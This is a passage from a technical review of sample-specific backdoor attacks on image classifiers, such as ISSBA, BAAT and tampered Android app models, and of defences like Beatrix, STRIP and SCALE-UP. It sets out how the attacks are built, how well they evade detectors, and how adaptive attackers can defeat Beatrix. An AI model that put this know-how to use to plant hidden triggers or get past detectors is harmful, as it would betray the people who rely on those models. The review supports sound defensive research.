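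The success rate stayed above 95% when Li and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the images. The attack hides the trigger well but not the false labels, which are less conspicuous when fewer images are poisoned. At 10%, the object dataset contains 10,000 marked images that all have the same label, in a class that started with 500. The target class ends up more than twenty times as large as any other, and about 95% of its images are marked pictures of something else. Even at 2%, it is about five times as large. A victim who counted the labels would notice, as would one who found bullfrogs in the "goldfish" folder.

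Attackers can reuse an encoder on a different dataset as long as the images are the same size. An encoder trained on faces gave a 99.4% attack success rate on the object classifier, and one trained on objects gave 99.5% on the face classifier. The backdoors also responded to images unlike their training data. Li and colleagues marked 1,000 everyday photographs from the COCO dataset and 1,000 images of random noise, and at least 99.9% of each kind activated the backdoor in both classifiers. Noise contains no objects or faces, so the classifiers must be responding to the mark and depend little on the rest of the image.

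### How invisible the trigger is

The usual measure of how much a mark alters an image is the *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 20·log₁₀(255 / r)

Here r is the root-mean-square change, a kind of average change per pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. ISSBA's marked images of objects had a PSNR of 27.2 dB. Solving for r gives 255 / 10^1.36, or about 11 of the 255 grey levels. The largest change to any pixel value in an image was typically about 83 levels. For faces, the PSNR was 28.7 dB, so r was about 9 levels.

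These changes are not small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, LIRA's limit of 0.005 allows a change of only 1.3 levels at any point. A uniform shift of 11 levels in a clear sky could be easy to see. ISSBA's residual escapes notice because the perceptual loss and the critic steer the changes towards places where the eye is unlikely to pick them up. StegaStamp's residual is likewise subtle in fine texture but sometimes shows in large smooth areas.

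The Blended square scored far better, at 45.8 dB, or an average change of 1.3 levels. But PSNR averages over the whole image, and the square covers only 400 of 50,176 pixels, or 0.8%. The average change inside the square is about 15 levels, and the square has straight edges. Li and colleagues point out that people can still see it clearly, especially against a dark background. PSNR therefore ranks a visible square above a mark that is harder to see. However, the claim that ISSBA is invisible rests on sample images that Li and colleagues judged to look natural. They did not ask volunteers to pick out the marked copies, as the WaNet and LIRA researchers did.

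Making the mark fainter might also make it harder to plant. In the experiments by Saberi and colleagues, the ResNet-50 read messages with PSNRs between 28 and 40 dB but failed to read those with PSNRs of 47 and 48 dB. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) provides similar evidence. It compares StegaStamp with two other hiding methods as triggers for models that edit pictures. StegaStamp gave the most effective backdoor and also caused the largest shift in the model's internal representation of the picture, which the paper assumes is the main reason for its success. LIRA avoided the trade-off between faintness and effectiveness through joint training, which an attacker who only supplies data cannot do.

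### Six defences

Li and colleagues argue that the main defences of the time all depended on a fixed trigger, and they tested ISSBA against six of them.

In tests of Fine-Pruning, pruning 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut the Blended attack's success rate to below 10%, while ISSBA's stayed above 95%. With VGG-16, ISSBA's rate in object classification was still above 95% after 60% of the neurons were pruned. These figures cover only the pruning half of the defence. Li and colleagues do not describe the fine-tuning that Liu and colleagues added, and later defences rely much more on fine-tuning than on pruning.

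*Neural Cleanse.* In the ResNet-18 models, ISSBA had a lower anomaly index than the two fixed triggers, and the recovered pattern did not resemble anything the attacker had used. In VGG-16 on faces, however, ISSBA had the highest anomaly index of the three attacks. Li and colleagues still count this as a success for ISSBA because the recovered pattern was meaningless. That is too generous, because a defender who only wants to decide whether to reject a model can use the anomaly index without the pattern. The exception is plausible because Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that works on every image, and faces are where ISSBA's triggers carry over from one image to another.

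Marked images gave more varied predictions under STRIP's blending than images with either fixed trigger did. Li and colleagues report entropy scores, not the share of marked images that STRIP would have missed, so this result can't be compared directly with Gao and colleagues' published miss rates.

SentiNet's heatmaps picked out the white squares but not ISSBA's trigger. This may be partly because ISSBA's residual covers the entire image, whereas SentiNet assumes a small trigger region. The trigger's variation between images also seems to matter. When Li and colleagues adapted an attack from video recognition that adds one fixed perturbation to the full image, the heatmaps consistently identified that trigger.

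The defence DF-TND examines a trained model without using its training data. It computes one perturbation meant to disturb the model on many inputs and measures how much each class's raw score rises. A class whose score rises far more than the others is probably the target of a backdoor. Li and colleagues searched nine combinations of settings for those that favoured the defence, but the target class still did not have the largest rise on either dataset. This tested the attack more strictly than a real defender could, because the researchers knew the target class and chose the settings that ranked it highest.

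Spectral Signatures takes the network's internal representations of a set of images and finds the direction in which they vary most. It scores each image by its distance from the average in that direction, and poisoned images should score high. In a test with about 50 clean and 50 marked images, the clean ones scored unexpectedly high. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method is designed to find a poisoned minority that stands out from a clean majority. The test sample had no clean majority, and in ISSBA's target class the poisoned images outnumber the clean ones by about twenty to one.

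In these tests, ISSBA evaded defences built for earlier attacks, usually by a wide margin. None of the defences was designed to counter hidden-message triggers, and Li and colleagues did not try to build one that was.

### Models taken from Android apps

Four years later, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, tried the same kind of trigger on models that app developers had released. Many phone apps carry their image classifier as a file inside the app, so anyone who downloads the app can extract it. The researchers collected 38,387 apps from the Google Play Store and a Chinese app store. They found 89 models in 66 of the apps, and 40 of those models classified images. They attacked the 11 image classifiers for which they could work out what the input and every output label meant. These models' tasks included reading traffic signs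 and banknotes, recognising retinal diseases and detecting pneumonia.

A model file in an app can make predictions but cannot be retrained directly. Wei and colleagues therefore rebuilt each network layer by layer in a trainable format, copied the weights across and checked that its outputs were identical to the original's. They didn't have the developers' training data, so they used the label names to work out what kind of pictures to collect. They marked some of these with a StegaStamp-style encoder, relabelled them, retrained the network and converted it back. An attacker can then replace the original file in the app with the altered one.

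This attacker is more powerful than the one Li and colleagues assume. The trigger comes from the same kind of encoder, but this attacker retrains the model and has to get the altered app onto someone's phone. Wei and colleagues assume that last step without demonstrating it.

| Attack on the 11 app models | Average clean accuracy | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.22% | – |
| Hidden string | 91.15% | 96.38% |
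| Fixed faint noise | 90.98% | 95.64% |
| BadNets square | 90.83% | 95.34% |
| DeepPayload | 87.90% | 83.88% |

The success rate of the hidden string ranged from 86.39% to 100%. Clean accuracy barely changed on average. Five of the eleven models became more accurate, probably because of the extra pictures in the retraining, but the pneumonia model dropped from 90.06% to 85.26%.

Wei and colleagues emphasise their attack's 12.5-point lead over DeepPayload, an earlier attack on app models. DeepPayload leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network that overrides the output when it detects the trigger, here a handwritten letter T. The detector that Wei and colleagues built for this comparison was right only 83.46% of the time, very close to DeepPayload's average success rate, so much of the lead may come from a mediocre detector. The hidden string led the two fixed triggers,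 which went through the same retraining, by about one point or less, and on some models it was behind.

Its main advantage over them is that it is harder to notice. In separate tests on ImageNet, its PSNR was 26.4 dB, against 20.9 dB for the fixed noise and 15.0 dB for the BadNets square. By the formula above, that is a typical change of 12 grey levels, against 23 and 45. Wei and colleagues did not run any backdoor defences on the altered models, so the study does not show whether the differences between triggers would protect a backdoor in a real app. One of their scenarios is also hard to reconcile with the method. They imagine a security camera that mistakes a rifle for a phone when a trigger appears in the scene, but the encoder needs the finished picture before it can compute the residual. The attacker would have to intercept the image between the camera and the classifier, or hold a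 marked photograph up to the lens, which might not preserve the mark.

Wei and colleagues recommend countermeasures that protect the app rather than target the trigger. Developers can encrypt the model and its label file, compile the model into native code that is harder to take apart, or release it only to users with a valid token. The label file is worth protecting, since 29 of the 40 image classifiers escaped attack because the researchers could not establish clearly enough what inputs the models took and what their outputs meant.

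## Does a trigger work only on its own image? (2020–2026)

Someone who has a marked image and its clean original can subtract the original from the marked image to recover the trigger. If that trigger also works on other images, they can use the backdoor without the generator. Researchers define "sample-specific" in two ways, and only the stricter definition rules this out.

### Different triggers can be interchangeable

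Li and colleagues require only that triggers differ between images, so a difference of one brightness level in one pixel would be enough. Nguyen and Tran's strict definition also requires each trigger to fail on every other image.

Suppose a generator stamps a small white frame in the corner of every picture and writes a serial number inside it, computed from the pixels so that no two pictures share one. This attack meets Li and colleagues' definition because every trigger is different. But if the classifier has learned to output "aeroplane" whenever it detects a white frame, a stamp copied from a picture of a ship works equally well on a picture of a cat. To meet the strict definition, the classifier would have to compute the number from the picture and compare it with the one in the frame.

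The CIFAR-10 model that Nguyen and Tran trained without their cross-trigger mode behaved much like this. It was about 10% accurate on images with borrowed triggers. A classifier that labelled every image an aeroplane would also score 10%, because a tenth of the test images are aeroplanes.

No trained network is likely to meet a condition that covers every pair of images, so in practice exclusiveness is a matter of degree.

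### Borrowed triggers on objects and faces

Li and colleagues measured how well ISSBA's hidden-string triggers work on images other than their own. For each test image, they picked another at random, computed its trigger and added that trigger to the first image. The attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on the object classifier, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the face classifier.

A face trigger therefore works almost as well as a universal one. The object triggers are more specific to their own images, but 23.3% is still high for a classifier with 200 classes, and an untampered classifier assigned almost none of the marked images to the target class.

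Li and colleagues suggest that the face triggers carry over to other images because most facial features are similar, and leave the question to later work. Their setup supports this explanation, since they aligned and cropped the faces before training, which puts eyes and mouths at roughly the same pixels in every picture. If the encoder places its changes around such features, the residual for one face will largely fit another.

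The two experiments also differ in how many marked images they used. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the object classifier trained on 10,000 and the face classifier on only about 3,000, so the face classifier may have learned a cruder rule for recognising the mark.

Several simple tests could separate these explanations:

- Shift a face's residual by a few pixels before adding it to another face. If alignment matters, the success rate should drop.
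- Add residuals computed from objects to faces. If they work too, the cause is a permissive classifier and not the likeness between faces.
- Train both classifiers on the same number of marked images.
- Check whether the object triggers that carry over come mainly from similar pictures, such as two photographs of the same breed of dog.

### Exclusiveness by design and by chance

The triggers' exclusiveness depends partly on the amount of cross-trigger training. When Nguyen and Tran raised its share of the training steps from 2.5% to 50%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with borrowed triggers rose from 80% to 93%. The triggers also stayed exclusive in a harder version of the attack, which makes the classifier assign each image to the class after its own instead of to a single target. In this version, accuracy with borrowed triggers was 94.34% on MNIST, 89.40% on CIFAR-10 and 94.29% on traffic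 signs.

The attack in *Imperceptible Sample-Specific Backdoor to DNN with Denoising Autoencoder* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) achieved high exclusiveness without any such training. It starts by making a visible change to the image. One version uses an edge detector to find the outlines and colours them dark red. The other versions colour the corner points or mix in 20% random noise. A *denoising autoencoder*, a network trained to restore the original from the altered picture, then removes most of the change. The remaining traces are hard to see, but a classifier can learn to detect them. The attacker poisons the training data with these restored images, as in ISSBA.

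The autoencoder takes less than three minutes to train and at most 26 milliseconds to mark an image. With 10% of the data poisoned, all three versions succeeded on at least 99.8% of test images. With 1% poisoned, they succeeded on about 94% of objects and more than 99% of faces. When Wang and colleagues added triggers from randomly chosen other images, almost none worked:

| Attack | Training against borrowed triggers | Test images | Result with another image's trigger |
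|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | No | Objects, 200 classes | 23.3% assigned to the target class |
| ISSBA | No | Faces, 100 people | 98.1% assigned to the target class |
| Denoising autoencoder | No | Objects, 200 classes | 0.08–0.24% assigned to the target class |
| Denoising autoencoder | No | Faces, 155 people | 0.54–1.52% assigned to the target class |
| Input-Aware | No | CIFAR-10 | About 90% given a wrong label |
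| Input-Aware | Yes | CIFAR-10 | 11.8% given a wrong label |

The Input-Aware figures count every error, including those the classifier would make on clean images, so they overstate how often a borrowed trigger activated the backdoor. The face figures are only roughly comparable with ISSBA's, because Wang and colleagues used smaller pictures and a different network, VGG-16. Still, the difference is too large for the similarity of faces to fully explain ISSBA's result. That similarity may have some effect, since borrowed triggers worked more often on faces than on objects in all three versions of the newer attack.

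Wang and colleagues do not explain why their triggers are so exclusive. The classifier may have learned to recognise pictures that have been through the autoencoder. The marked objects scored only about 0.73 against their originals on a standard scale of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so the autoencoder probably loses fine detail as well as removing the red lines. The trigger would then consist partly of detail taken away from one picture. Adding that trigger to a second picture would leave the second picture's detail in place and add faint outlines from the first.

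If this is right, the trigger is exclusive, but someone with a similar autoencoder could perhaps activate the backdoor without knowing about the red edges. Running clean pictures through the autoencoder without colouring anything first would be an easy way to check this, but Wang and colleagues report no such test.

### How exact a trigger has to be

Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023) use "exclusivity" in *BELT* for a different property: how little a trigger can change before it stops working. "Precision" is a clearer name for it here. They search for the largest change that still activates the backdoor and compare it with the largest the pixel limits allow. The score is near 0% if almost any altered trigger works, and near 100% if only the original does.

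On CIFAR-10, the BadNets patch scored 0%, ISSBA 21.98% and Input-Aware 6.18%. To raise the score, Qiu and colleagues added correctly labelled training images that carried the trigger with a random 20% of it masked. The cross-trigger mode uses the same idea, but it teaches the classifier to reject triggers made for other images instead of damaged ones. The BadNets score rose to 84.55%, and the model then passed Neural Cleanse. The ISSBA score barely improved, to 23.73%.

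A precise trigger need not be exclusive to one image. The improved BadNets patch is precise, but it is fixed and works on every picture. The reverse is also possible, since Nguyen and Tran's triggers mostly fail on the wrong picture but tolerate blurring. When they blurred their marked CIFAR-10 images, the attack still succeeded 99.61% of the time, although the same blurring cut accuracy on clean images from 94.65% to 69.30%.

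A trigger used as a key should work only on its own picture, but it should survive small changes to that picture, which may be compressed or resized on its way to the model. Qiu and colleagues warn that too much precision makes a trigger fragile. Their improved patch, however, still had a success rate of 90.54% under the strongest random noise tested, while clean accuracy fell to 69.79%.

### Triggers that the generator never made

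Borrowing is only one way to get a trigger. Someone with a copy of the model can also try to compute a new one.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made new trigger patches for classifiers backdoored with a fixed patch. They put a noise-removing network in front of the backdoored classifier and combined the classifier's predictions over many noisy copies of each image. Adversarial examples computed against this smoothed classifier contained visible blotches, often in the colours of the hidden trigger. A person then made a new patch by cropping a blotch or copying its colour.

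On one classifier with five ImageNet classes, the best new patch succeeded 89.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the attacker's own patch. When Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean classifiers, the resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate test, five volunteers who were new to backdoors made patches that worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This is good evidence that the poisoning itself made the model vulnerable to people other than the attacker. However, the method looks for patches, and Sun and colleagues say it does not directly apply to more sophisticated triggers such as warps.

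Abad, Franch and colleagues extended the question to sample-specific triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026). They argue that different-looking triggers can have the same effect inside the network. To find that effect, they average the network's internal representation φ separately over clean and triggered images, and take the direction d from the first average to the second. In a BadNets model, moving a clean image's representation along d by 60% of the usual distance raised the probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

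They then compute a new trigger for each image x by adjusting its pixels, within a fixed limit, to maximise

−CE(f(x), target) + β·⟨φ(x), d⟩

The first term is high when the model f outputs the target class (CE is the cross-entropy loss). The second is high when the representation has moved far along d, and β sets its weight. With a limit of 32 brightness levels per pixel, the new triggers had these success rates against Input-Aware models:

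| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.36% | 97.98% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.96% | 95.72% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.44% | 70.82% |

Inputs that the original generator never produced can therefore reach the target class in a model with a sample-specific backdoor, but it is less clear that they do so through the backdoor. A change of 32 levels is large, and adversarial examples of that size also fool most ordinary classifiers. Abad and colleagues found that the original triggers had almost no effect on clean models but, unlike Sun and colleagues, did not compute new triggers for clean models. They argue that the second term keeps the search on the backdoor's route. However, they also found that moving along d mainly raises the target class's score, so any push towards that class may move the representation along d to some extent.

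In their own comparison, an ordinary targeted attack that uses no information about d reached 93.63% on the CIFAR-10 Input-Aware model with the same pixel limit. With a limit of 8 levels, it reached only 22.34% on that model, compared with more than 96% on models with each of the other three backdoors. Input-Aware therefore seems harder to activate with small changes, but without a clean model for comparison, we cannot tell whether this backdoor made the target class any easier to reach.

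In practice, computing d requires images with the original trigger, so an outsider who has only the model would have to rely on the ordinary attack. Anyone using that attack is also unlikely to activate the backdoor by accident. When Abad and colleagues computed changes that only had to cause any error, the target class was among the least common results.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can plan from the start to use new triggers. The victim's training data contain one fixed trigger, called the anchor, and the attacker later uses related triggers that the victim's model has never seen. The attacker builds the anchor and the later triggers with a separate dataset and model. The attacker chooses the anchor so that images carrying it form a tight cluster in the model's internal representation, well inside the target class, then generates variants of the anchor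 and keeps those whose images land near that cluster.

A variant is certain to work on most images if

a + r < γ / (2L)

Here a is the distance from the centre of the anchor's cluster to the centre of the variant's, and r is the radius around the variant's centre that contains most of its images. The margin γ is the target class's lead over the runner-up at the anchor's centre, and L is the most that any class's score can change per unit of distance. The safe distance is γ/(2L), with the factor of 2 because the target's score can fall while another class's rises. If γ is 6 and L is 1, the safe distance is 3. If 95% of a variant's images lie within 1.5 of a centre that is 1 away from the anchor's, a + r is 2.5 and at least 95% of the images will activate the backdoor. If the centre is 2 away, a + r is 3.5 and the guarantee no longer holds, though the variant may still work.

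With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the unseen triggers averaged at least 90% success on each of 25 combinations of dataset and network. A test on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned shows that triggers work best when they come from a restricted range and stay close to the anchor. The anchor itself succeeded 99.5% of the time, and variants from a trained generator 97.1%. Random variants from the same range succeeded 75.0% of the time, or 93.5% after Feng and colleagues discarded those too far from the anchor. Variants from outside the range succeeded 10.1% of the time, about the rate of random guessing among ten classes.

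*Lilith* does not show that ISSBA or Input-Aware triggers have such substitutes, because its own triggers don't depend on the image and its attacker deliberately created a region that many triggers can reach. Feng and colleagues included both older attacks in a comparison using unseen triggers, and most of the attacks they compared lost more of their success than *Lilith* did.

### What a key or a user's mark would need

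A company could train its model to be accurate only on inputs with triggers, and give its customers the means to add them. If the model runs on the company's server, the main danger is that a thief could copy a trigger from someone else's query. ISSBA would offer almost no protection on faces. On objects, if each stolen trigger had an independent 23.3% chance of working on a given picture, a thief with ten would have a 93% chance that at least one works. If each had the 0.24% chance measured for the edge-based triggers, the figure would be about 2%.

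If customers hold a copy of the model, the key must also resist triggers computed from that copy, as in the forged-trigger attacks on protected models. None of these studies shows a sample-specific trigger that resists such forgery. Abad and colleagues' results suggest that a large enough change to the image will often succeed, whatever the reason.

A mark that identifies a user must also stop doing so when someone moves it to another picture. Otherwise, that person could copy Alice's mark and send queries in her name. The figures above do not show whether sample-specific triggers meet this requirement, because they measure how a classifier responds to a borrowed trigger, whereas a company would read the name with a decoder. Li and colleagues did not run their decoder on images with borrowed triggers. A residual might activate the backdoor on the wrong face even if the decoder can no longer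 read a string from it.

A model owner controls training and can therefore use the cross-trigger mode to make triggers more exclusive. Nguyen and Tran showed that this mode works on handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and traffic signs, but they did not try it on faces, where ISSBA's triggers were least exclusive.

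## Detecting marked images and infected models (2021–2026)

Poisoning attacks usually need false labels as well as hidden triggers, and anyone who compares the images with their labels can spot the mismatches, such as ISSBA's bullfrogs labelled "goldfish". This check is tedious and requires the training data, but not the model or a set of clean images for comparison. It still works when every image has a different trigger, because the inspector isn't looking for the trigger.

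### Attacks that keep the correct labels

In a *clean-label attack*, the attacker marks only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with WaNet and ISSBA on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs. Even with 400 of the 500 training images in the target class marked, neither attack succeeded on more than 2.2% of test images.

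The first of their two reasons is that a photograph of a goldfish labelled "goldfish" already contains a goldfish, so the classifier can reduce its loss without learning the mark. These ordinary features are hard to suppress. When Zhu and colleagues distorted every training image with adversarial noise of up to 16 brightness levels, a VGG-16 network still classified 76.7% of clean test images correctly, down from 86.0%.

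The second is that sample-specific triggers are harder to learn than fixed ones. To show this, they took the residual from a single ISSBA image and added it unchanged to the other images. This fixed version succeeded more often than the original attack at every poisoning rate, with a gap of more than 30 points when they poisoned 1% of the data. Residuals from two other images gave the same result, as did a similar test with WaNet. They also proved, for a simplified model of training, that a classifier's average confidence in the target class is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with a sample-specific one.

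Strengthening the mark raised WaNet's success rate to 60.0% with the strongest warp tested, but raised ISSBA's to only 1.5%, even with its residual amplified eightfold. In both cases, the images had visible blurring or ringing.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that a strong mark looks like noise to people when it is unrelated to the picture's content. Their own attack, first presented in *BAAT* (2022), therefore changes an attribute people would use to describe the picture. For faces, a hair-editing network gives the target person a purple hi-top, a tall, flat-topped hairstyle, in some of their photographs. For objects, another network repaints photographs as oil paintings. The labels stay correct. After training, the attacker can give anyone the same hairstyle, and the classifier will often identify them as the target person. The change can be large because viewers see it as part of the picture,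 and its pixels vary between pictures because the editor fits the hair to each head.

The table gives attack success rates for the same number of marked images in each column:

| Attack | Faces, VGG-16 | Faces, ResNet-18 | Objects, VGG-16 | Objects, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, false labels | 71.90% | 29.25% | 76.42% | 40.82% |
| WaNet, correct labels | 14.45% | 9.90% | 2.16% | 0.96% |
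| ISSBA, false labels | 9.15% | 8.75% | 1.46% | 1.78% |
| ISSBA, correct labels | 4.70% | 4.15% | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| BAAT, correct labels | 78.15% | 80.60% | 66.44% | 59.28% |

Keeping the correct labels made a large difference to WaNet's results. ISSBA's results are little evidence either way, because the attack had already failed with false labels. BAAT lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 points on faces and slightly raised it on objects, probably because the repainted pictures added useful variety.

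BAAT's edits go undetected when images are checked one at a time, but someone who looks at the whole class might notice them. The face dataset had 400 training photographs of each person, and Zhu and colleagues edited 80% of the target's, giving that person purple hair in 320 photographs. They assume that the dataset's users don't know what each person looks like, and they did not ask volunteers to look for anything odd. With 60% of the target's photographs edited, the attack still succeeded more than half the time. BAAT is sample-specific only in the weaker sense that the pixel changes differ between images. Anyone with a similar hair editor could probably activate the backdoor.

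### Traces in an image's frequencies

A program can also search for marks that people overlook. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used the discrete cosine transform, the same tool that JPEG compression uses, to rewrite each image as a sum of waves. For a row of N pixels, the strength of the wave with frequency k is

X_k = Σₙ xₙ · cos(π·k·(n + ½) / N)

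where n runs from 0 to N − 1. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies describe abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Most of a photograph's content is in the low frequencies, so even a little extra at the high end stands out.

Generators tend to add high frequencies because they build a full-sized pattern from a smaller one, which is called *upsampling*. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 10, 12, 14 and 16. A crude generator might make two values, 11 and 15, and repeat each to produce 11, 11, 15 and 15. Each pixel changes by only one level, but the smooth slope becomes a step, and the strength of the highest frequency goes from −0.45 to 2.16. Real generators smooth the result with further layers, but earlier research on computer-generated images had found that upsampling still leaves traces.

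Zeng and colleagues trained the detector, a classifier, on the frequencies of clean images and of copies damaged with random blocks, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. It needs neither the suspect model nor an example of the trigger, but it does need many clean images similar to those it will check. For CIFAR-10, they used all 50,000 training images. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 did badly on traffic signs. Its reported accuracy there implies that it flagged more than 60% of the clean images.

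The detector caught 98.5% of marked images on average, but this is little evidence that it works on sample-specific triggers, because the main tests did not include Input-Aware or ISSBA. The closest attack tested uses a generator to add a facial feature, such as a smile, to photographs of celebrities. The detector found every marked face, though its overall accuracy of 93.96% implies that it also flagged about 12% of the clean ones. The generators in Input-Aware and ISSBA also expand a compact summary into a full-sized pattern, so they probably leave similar traces. An attacker who expects this check can train a generator to avoid high frequencies, and Zeng and colleagues themselves designed smooth triggers that lack high frequencies.

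### Beatrix and the correlations between features

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, built a detector, Beatrix, specifically for triggers that differ between images. If a trigger makes a model label a ship as an aeroplane, the picture still contains no aeroplane, so the features the model computes from it should differ somehow from those of real aeroplanes. Earlier detectors mainly compared the features' averages, which are too similar under the Input-Aware attack to separate triggered images from real ones reliably. Beatrix also compares how the features vary together.

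A convolutional layer has many *channels*, each of which responds to some local pattern and outputs a grid of numbers showing where that pattern occurs. If there are n channels and each grid has m positions, the features form a table v with n rows and m columns. The *Gram matrix* is

G = v·vᵀ

Beatrix computes the entry for channels i and j by multiplying their values position by position and adding the products. The entry is large when both channels are active in the same places.

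Take an invented case with two channels and two positions. In a clean image, both channels have the values 1 and 3. In a marked image, the first channel has 1 and 3, but the second has 3 and 1. Every channel averages 2 in both images, yet the Gram matrices differ:

| | Clean: channel 1 | Clean: channel 2 | Marked: channel 1 | Marked: channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
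| Channel 2 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The Gram matrix entry for the two channels is 1·1 + 3·3 = 10 in the clean image and 1·3 + 3·1 = 6 in the marked one, because the channels no longer peak in the same place. More generally, if a group of feature vectors has mean μ and covariance S, the expected Gram matrix is μμᵀ + S, so two groups with the same mean but different covariances have different expected Gram matrices.

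Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p), which give more weight to strong activations. With p = 2, the shared entry in the example is 9.06 for the clean image and 4.24 for the marked one, so the relative gap grows from 40% to 53%. Detection stopped improving beyond the fourth order.

The defender then computes a *deviation score*. For each class, the defender first computes these matrices for some clean images and records the median of each entry and, as in Neural Cleanse, the median distance from it (the MAD). An entry counts as normal if it lies within 10 MADs of the median. Outside that range, its deviation is its distance from the nearest limit, divided by that limit. The score is the average deviation over all distinct entries.

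Suppose the shared entry in the example has a median of 10 and a MAD of 0.2 among clean images, so the normal range is 8 to 12. The marked image's value of 6 deviates by (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25. The other two distinct entries are normal, so the score is 0.25/3, or about 0.08. The defender picks a threshold so that most clean images, for example 95%, score below it.

Beatrix can also identify the class that the attacker targeted, once the model has classified a batch of images. It uses the deviation scores to split the images assigned to each class into two groups, P and Q, and then applies a *two-sample test*, which asks whether both groups could come from the same distribution. The test builds on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy:

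MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2·E[k(p, q)]

Here k(x, x′) = exp(−β‖x − x′‖²) measures how similar two feature vectors are, and E is an average over pairs. The result is zero if the average similarity is 0.6 both within and between the groups, and 1 if it is 0.6 within each group but 0.1 between them. Ma and colleagues subtract two penalty terms that make the test more dependable for small or unequal groups. They compare the classes using the same kind of anomaly index as Neural Cleanse and flag any class with an index of at least e², or about 7.4.

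The defender needs access to the model's internal layers and a few clean images. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class, though 8 were enough to identify the infected class. The method still worked when up to 5 of the 30 contained triggers. The method also needs triggered inputs, so it cannot show that a model is clean before anyone has used the backdoor.

Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with STRIP, SentiNet and SCAn, an earlier method that assumes each class's features follow a normal distribution. The table shows the share of marked images that each detected:

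| Detector | Input-Aware, traffic signs | Input-Aware, CIFAR-10 | ISSBA, ImageNet objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 23.0% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| SentiNet | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 83.3% | 28.6% | 45.8% |
| Beatrix | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

Beatrix identified the target class in 41 of 43 Input-Aware models for traffic signs, all 10 for CIFAR-10, and 17 of 20 ISSBA models. Neural Cleanse identified it in 8, 4 and 7 of them, respectively. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean inputs, Beatrix also detected 89.9% of WaNet images and 75.2% of texts in an attack where a language model writes a different trigger sentence for each input.

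These results are strong, but half of the test images carried triggers, and the share would be far smaller in real use. Beatrix's precision on CIFAR-10 was 95.4%, which implies that it flagged about 4.8% of clean images. If one image in a thousand carried a trigger, Beatrix would raise about 48 false alarms for every marked image it caught. On traffic signs, it flagged only about 0.2% of clean images.

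Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about Beatrix and trains the model to give marked images the same Gram matrices as real members of the target class. With heavy emphasis on this goal, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 40.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate, but clean accuracy dropped to 69.5%, which a buyer would notice. Moderate emphasis worked better for the attacker. Clean accuracy was 89.8%, about four points below the ordinary attack, and Beatrix caught only 51.7% of marked images at a 1% false-alarm rate.

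### Predictions that are too stable

SCALE-UP (2023) needs less access than Beatrix because it uses only the model's predicted labels. It multiplies an image's pixel values by several factors, capping them at the maximum brightness, and counts how often the label stays the same. A clean image's label tends to change as the image washes out, whereas a strong trigger may keep the label the same. The test doesn't require clean images, although a few help to set the baseline for each class.

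IBD-PSC (2024) changes the model instead of the image. It amplifies the parameters of the model's batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features, and checks whether the model's confidence in its original answer stays high. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of clean images. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes IBD-PSC as generalising better than earlier detectors.

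Both methods resemble STRIP in treating unusual stability as suspicious, but neither mixes another picture into the input, so a sample-specific trigger may still match its image and be detected. Success depends on the trigger. On BAAT, SCALE-UP had an AUROC (the probability that a random marked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one) of 0.472 for faces and 0.310 for objects. Guessing would score 0.5. On objects, the clean images kept their labels more reliably than the marked ones. A defender could reverse the test to catch BAAT, but it would then miss the fixed patches that it normally detects.

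Other detectors corrupt the image in several ways and look for inconsistent changes in the prediction. Abbasi and colleagues warn that attackers can evade such checks with triggers that depend on the input or survive these transformations.

### Searching for a trigger that depends on the image

Wang, Mei and colleagues criticised earlier methods such as Neural Cleanse for assuming a fixed pattern. They instead search for a network that transforms images and has a consistent effect on the model's internal features, though the pixel changes can differ from image to image. The search needs the model's weights and some clean images.

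BTI-DBF (2024) starts from the clean behaviour, which the defender can observe, and works towards the unknown trigger in two steps:

1. Using clean images, it finds a set of internal features that are sufficient for correct classification. The remaining features may belong to a backdoor.
2. It trains a generator to alter images so that the first set of features barely changes while the remaining features change as much as possible.

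The generator takes the image as input, so it can imitate an attacker's trigger generator instead of a single pattern. The defender also doesn't have to search every possible target class separately, but again needs the weights and some clean images. Zhu and colleagues classify BTI-DBF as a pre-processing defence because the recovered generator can help train a network that cleans incoming images. The defender can also use the generator to repair the model.

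### An attack that hides from Beatrix

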